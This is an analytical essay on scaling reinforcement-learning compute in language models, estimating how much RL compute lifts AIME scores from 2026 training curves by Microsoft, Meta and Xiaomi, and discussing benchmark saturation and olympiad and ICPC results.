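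The evidence since then fits the direction of the forecast better than its exact date. Grok 4's chart suggests that xAI reached equal shares of RL and pretraining compute in 2025. Ord wrote that November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close but not quite there. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord estimated in February that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute. These are outside estimates, and a laboratory's own figures could overturn them.

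Ord expected room for another tenfold increase after that, because OpenAI had already used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for its usual models. He therefore predicted only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not expect companies to abandon RL. He thought compute scaling would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as before, unless someone found a new way to use compute.

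Ord also suggested dividing compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2, which follows from his exchange rates. If each kind of compute adds a fixed number of points per tenfold increase, the best way to divide a fixed budget is in proportion to those points, and Ord's rates imply 45, 15 and 30 points on AIME. RL should then get a third as much compute as pretraining, a level Grok 4 had already passed. If pretraining adds 20 points instead of 45, RL should get three-quarters as much. Both calculations leave out skills that only RL can teach, and they treat inference compute as a one-time amount, although it grows with the number of users.

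In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord added that RL works mainly on skills whose answers a program can check, and only where companies care enough to train for them. Benchmarks tend to measure those same skills, so he thinks they now overstate a model's ability at everything else. A small RL width on the AIME may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly RL improves other abilities.

If growth in RL compute slows from its pace between o1 and o3 to fourfold a year, three orders of magnitude would take five years instead of 9 to 15 months. Better methods could shorten that. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, argues that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by about 1.4, which together add an order of magnitude every 1.6 years even if spending stops growing. If the threefold improvement from algorithms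 applied to RL and came on top of fourfold growth in compute, three orders of magnitude would take a little under three years.

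## Laboratory training curves of 2026 and the limits of AIME as a measure

All the RL curves in Ord's argument came from OpenAI. In 2026, Microsoft, Meta and Xiaomi published curves from their own large RL runs. Microsoft's curve is the most useful for the AIME, because its RL began from a model that had never trained on reasoning traces. But it was published without compute figures, and the only curve with a published compute figure is for software engineering. The best models also now score so close to 100% on the AIME that the test can no longer measure how far above the upper line they are.

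### Microsoft's run from a model without reasoning traces

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model that has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, followed by 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. By the usual formula, this took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. The company added no text written by language models and tried to remove any from the web pages it used. The base model should therefore have learned little from the outputs of other developers' RL-trained models, unlike most base models since 2025.

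Microsoft AI then trained three copies of the model with RL, one on science, mathematics and contest programming, one on software tasks that require tools, and one on helpfulness and safety. The AIME curve comes from the science and mathematics copy. To make the finished model, the company trained a fresh copy on solutions from all three specialists and added a short final round of RL. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, or 14.6 questions out of 15, and 94.5% on AIME 2026. These scores were measured after the merging step, so they are not the last points of the RL curve.

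The RL algorithm was a variant of GRPO with much larger groups than DeepSeek's, which had 16 answers each. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the program dropped the problem if the pass rate was below 5% or above 80%. Otherwise the model made a full set of 128 attempts, and the program kept the problem only if the pass rate was between 10% and 80%.

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts will almost never pass the second filter. The model therefore trains on a problem only after it can solve it about one time in ten, and stops once the problem becomes easy. This avoids wasting updates on groups with almost nothing to compare, but it also makes the training problems harder as the score rises. R1-Zero's curve and Microsoft's might have different slopes for this reason alone.

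Microsoft AI also compared the written solutions of weaker and stronger versions from the same run. One AIME 2024 problem requires finding three values of a constant that give a function its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker version guessed the positions of the minimum from numbers in the question and answered 704. The stronger version derived four candidates, checked each one, rejected the one that put a minimum at a negative number, and correctly answered 240. On another problem, the stronger version tested an uncertain part of its argument on a one-square grid. These examples can't show how common each habit was, but they suggest that careful checking was part of what the model gained between the two human lines.

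### A width for the AIME 2025 curve

For AIME 2025, the lower line is 6 questions, or 40%, and the upper line is 12, or 80%. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) plots the score on an axis from 20% to 100%, which is consistent with a start below the lower line but does not establish the starting score. The company gives the length of its runs only in thousands of steps and does not report total RL compute, so the width cannot be calculated directly.

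Microsoft AI describes the improvement as log-linear, which allows a conditional estimate. If the score rose from 20% to 97% in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the 40 points between the human lines would make up 52% of the 77-point gain and take up the same share of the line's width. If the line ran from step 100 to step 5,000, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude, the distance between the human lines would be about 0.9 orders of magnitude in steps. That distance would be greater if the starting score were higher or the straight part began earlier. The step numbers are invented, so this estimate only illustrates the likely scale.

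A width in steps also doesn't account for the attempts getting longer. The company first capped them at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap four times to 128,000. A batch of attempts that fills the final cap contains 16 times as many tokens as one that fills the first.

The table shows how much this could matter if training runs for 1,000 steps at each cap, the average attempt always uses the same fraction of the cap, and the model crosses the lower line at the end of the 8,000-token stage.

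| Cap in force when the model finishes the stage and reaches 80% | Width in steps | Width in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.70 | 1.49 |

The width in tokens is about twice the width in steps, but the real correction is probably smaller because many attempts stayed short even under the highest cap. For R1-Zero, the equivalent correction was between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude. Adding up to 0.8 to the illustrative 0.9 would put Microsoft's width between about 1 and 2 orders of magnitude, within R1-Zero's range and below the 3 from OpenAI's plots.

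The cap also affects the reward. Microsoft AI subtracted up to 0.25 from an attempt's reward, in proportion to the problem's pass rate and the fraction of the cap the attempt used. On a problem with a pass rate of 80%, an attempt of 8,000 tokens lost 0.2 under the first cap but only 0.025 under the 64,000-token cap. There was no penalty under the 128,000-token cap. The model could therefore think longer with a smaller penalty later in the run, so part of the climb came from extra inference compute.

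Each of Microsoft's training batches held 7,040 sequences, made by joining shorter attempts together. If every sequence were 128,000 tokens long, 5,000 steps would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18% of pretraining compute, and would increase the total by 0.07 orders of magnitude. This is a rough upper limit for the batches. Most sequences were probably much shorter, although attempts that the filters discarded would have used additional compute.

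The company's largest RL job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 to generate attempts and 768 to update the model. A job that size would take 21 hours to use as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run, and its chips are newer and faster than DeepSeek's.

### A curve made of several runs

Microsoft AI's AIME curve is pieced together from several RL runs. Early in the project, small numerical differences between the chips generating attempts and the chips updating the model sometimes built up until the score collapsed. Restarting from a checkpoint just before a collapse often failed because the model was already damaged. The company instead trained a copy of the base model on successful solutions from the RL-trained model, then resumed RL from that copy, a method it calls self-distillation.

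About a million solutions were enough for the new copy to match the old model. Solutions from several late checkpoints worked better than solutions from the last one alone, probably because they were more varied. Solutions from very early checkpoints lowered the score, and the model then needed many RL steps to recover.

If the solutions averaged 20,000 tokens, training on a million of them would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, only 0.06% of pretraining compute. A step count leaves out this compute. The restarts also complicate the width, because a score can cross a line, collapse and cross it again. If the first crossing counts, the width includes the steps the company lost to the collapse. The number of lost steps depends more on the software of early 2026 than on how hard the AIME is.

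Microsoft AI also used self-distillation to move to newer base models during the run. If a model crossed the lower line on an older base and the upper line on a better one, part of the improvement came from pretraining. A change of base could also make the later part of the curve steeper, as more pretraining did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. The company was improving its algorithm and software too, so its curve joins models made with different methods, as pretraining curves often do.

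A laboratory could now measure the width cleanly by repeating the run without restarts, using the final recipe and base model, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

### Muse Spark and answers that became shorter

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots RL progress for a model Meta released in April 2026. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 rose log-linearly with RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems kept out of training.

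Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. The evidence for variety is fairly weak because it comes from only 16 attempts at each training problem. Some open models lost coverage after RL when measured at 1,024 attempts, and a loss is least likely to show on training problems. The held-out curve is better evidence that the gains carry over to new problems, but Meta does not name the test or give human scores for it.

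The steps cannot be converted into FLOP either, because that requires the model's parameter count and architecture. *Life After Llama*, an article on the model's release, lists both among the details that Meta did not disclose.

The AIME results are more informative about answer length. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time. At first, the model improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Its answers later grew longer again as its performance improved further.

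Meta's model kept solving the problems after its answers shrank, which it could not have done if RL had only taught it to spend more tokens. This supports the view that RL can improve reasoning at a given length. Ord credited most of the gain in Anthropic's models to longer thinking, but his comparison covered only the step to a first reasoning model. Meta did not publish the token counts and scores needed to measure the improvement at fixed length.

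As the answers get shorter, each step uses less compute, so the width in compute can be larger or smaller than the width in steps, depending on where the model crosses the two lines.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a simpler pattern in contest programming, where accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens across successive checkpoints. The pattern held for several RL configurations, but the paper presents it only as a regularity of its own setup.

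Where the pattern holds, the width depends on how quickly RL lengthens the answers. At Ord's rate for inference, answers must become 1.6 orders of magnitude longer for a model to go from solving 5 AIME questions to solving 12. For the RL width to be 3 orders of magnitude, answers would have to become about 3.3 times longer with each tenfold increase in RL compute. If a length penalty halved that growth on a logarithmic scale and changed nothing else, the width would double to 6 orders of magnitude. Muse Spark suggests that a penalty also changes how much a model does with each token, because it learned to do more. A penalty can therefore make an RL curve look shallow while producing a model that is cheaper to use.

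### Xiaomi's RL bill

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports how much compute its RL used and plots scores against it, both of which Microsoft and Meta left out. The scores are from DeepSWE, a test of long software development tasks, for a large model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, or about 25,000 attempts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. R1-Zero, by comparison, learned from about 30 billion tokens in its whole run.

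The compute estimates below assume 30 steps, which is the length of the training timeline Xiaomi shows, and 8 operations per active parameter per token, as in the R1-Zero estimate. Pretraining compute excludes mid-training.

| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Cost of RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
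| DeepSWE score, start of RL | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| DeepSWE score, end of RL | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Estimated RL compute (FLOP) | about 3 × 10^22 | about 1 × 10^22 |
| RL as a share of pretraining compute | about 0.4% | about 0.3% |

The Pro run cost 13 times as much as R1-Zero's but used only three or four times as much arithmetic by this estimate. The formula probably leaves out a good deal of arithmetic. Attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, and at that length the model does substantial extra work relating each token to earlier ones. Xiaomi also used another model to compare and grade the attempts, which took 12.7% of the Pro budget. Writing attempts took 43.8% and updating the model 43.5%.

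Cumulative compute grew about thirtyfold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, from the first step to the thirtieth. If all the improvement came between those steps, Pro gained about 10 points per order of magnitude and Flash about 12. Some of it may have come during the first step, so these figures are closer to upper limits. They are lower than the 15 or 16 points on OpenAI's AIME plots, but a point on DeepSWE isn't equivalent to a point on the AIME. Nobody has set human skill levels for DeepSWE scores, which would be needed to convert these slopes into the amount of compute between one level and another.

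Xiaomi's starting point also differs from Microsoft's. Its mid-training included recorded attempts at agent tasks, and it trained the models briefly on worked examples before RL. Both models had therefore already learned much about how to approach such work, and they began RL with high scores. The run is good evidence that RL can add 14 to 17 points with little compute at that stage, but we can infer little from it about how much compute the earlier points took.

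In a separate experiment on Flash, Xiaomi ran RL on coding problems with and without a grader that gave more credit to the better of the successful attempts. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer, many hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, length grew slowly and the gains continued through step 52. The curve from the run without the grader would have suggested that RL had reached its limit, when the reward was the cause.

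The MiMo runs also show how widely estimates of the best RL share differ. When Shen and colleagues extended their fitted law for chess, the best share of total compute for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Xiaomi's share was well under 1% by the FLOP estimate, while xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested a share near 50%. Chess models have only one skill to learn, so more of their budget can go to practising it. A general model's pretraining has to supply knowledge for thousands of other uses, so Xiaomi's low share is not by itself a sign that it stopped RL too early.

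### When the AIME runs out of questions

A score of 97% on the AIME means less than one wrong answer per 30 problems on average. In the AIME 2025 results that Microsoft AI collected from other models' developers for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 93.1%. A better model could raise the top score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

If the curve is S-shaped, the distance above the upper line is very hard to estimate. The readings from OpenAI's o3 plot implied a gain of 0.76 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in RL compute. At that rate, going from the upper line, at 80%, to 97% would take 2.7 orders of magnitude, about as much as going from 5 questions to 12. With only 30 problems, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of problems alone. That score is consistent with a true rate of 94%, which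 would put the model 1.8 orders of magnitude above the upper line, and with a true rate of 99.5%, which would put it 5.1 above.

An error in the answer key or an ambiguous question would matter just as much. On a pooled set of 30 problems, one disputed problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than the gap between 97% and a perfect score.

A harder contest can still separate models that the AIME cannot. One is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is for strong high-school students. Three of the models in Microsoft's comparison have scores on both the February 2026 HMMT and the 2026 AIME.

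| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 94.5% | 84.9% |

The three models' AIME scores are within 2 points of each other, or about half a question in a set of 30. Their HMMT scores span 10 points, and MAI-Thinking-1 moves ahead of GLM-5.1. The gap between those two could easily be luck, but Kimi's lead is larger. Each company ran its own tests, so differences in settings may also contribute. DeepSeek V4, which has no AIME score in the comparison, reached 95.2% on HMMT, so scores on that contest are also nearing the maximum.

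Neither the saturation of the AIME nor the spread of scores on HMMT changes how much reinforcement learning compute it takes to go from 40% to 80% on the AIME. A laboratory can still measure that amount from its early checkpoints. But the finished models of 2026 all score above 80%, so their final scores give no further information about it. None of these scores measures the ability to write proofs.

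Microsoft's training set shows how far the usual RL recipe is from teaching a model to write proofs. A third of the problems in its main science and mathematics collection were originally requests for a proof. Microsoft rewrote them as questions with a definite answer, or dropped them where it could not, because checking proofs would have required a stronger AI judge. A model can improve a lot on such questions without having to justify each step.

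### Olympiad proofs and the programming finals

Human contests that require proofs, and the hardest programming contests, measure ability above the AIME's ceiling. At the IMO, students have nine hours over two days for six problems, each worth 7 points. In 2025, the gold-medal threshold was 35 out of 42.

| Contest and system | Result | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | The IMO's own coordinators |
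| IMO 2025, an experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| IMO 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 | 5 of 6 problems | DeepSeek's own claim, made after the contest |
| ICPC World Finals 2025, OpenAI's models | 12 of 12 problems | Automatic tests |
| ICPC World Finals 2025, Gemini Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | Automatic tests |

Gemini Deep Think's score is the best supported of the mathematics results, because the contest coordinators graded it by the same criteria as students' work. OpenAI published its model's proofs so mathematicians could check them, but the contest did not certify the score. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which put them exactly on the gold threshold.

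Neither company disclosed its RL compute, but the dates allow a loose estimate for OpenAI. Its o1 was just below the upper AIME line in September 2024, and its experimental model reached the gold threshold ten months later. If OpenAI's RL compute had kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it did between o1 and o3, it would have grown by 2 to 3.3 orders of magnitude in that time. Going from the upper AIME line to gold-level proofs would then have taken at most about 3 orders of magnitude more RL compute with the methods of 2025. The increase would be smaller if growth slowed as Epoch AI expected. Part of the improvement also came from better methods, and the IMO model could think for hours on a problem, so reaching gold with o1's method and thinking time might take a much larger increase.

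DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, shows more of the method. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for another that wrote them. This addressed the obstacle that had kept proofs out of R1-Zero's training. The model is roughly the same size and design as DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base, so going from just below the upper AIME line to gold-level proofs did not require a much larger model. The improvement came with a new kind of reward and, for the best results, needed a great deal of inference compute to write, check and revise many candidate proofs. DeepSeek did not report the RL compute, so the result can't be used to estimate how much the improvement requires.

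At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, university teams of three had five hours to solve 12 programming problems. The best student team solved 11. OpenAI's models solved all 12; GPT-5 solved most of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest. OpenAI's o3 had already passed both Codeforces thresholds, so the finals show how far beyond them RL-trained models went within a year. OpenAI and Google published no RL compute for these systems either, and a perfect score here, as on AIME, can't measure further improvement.
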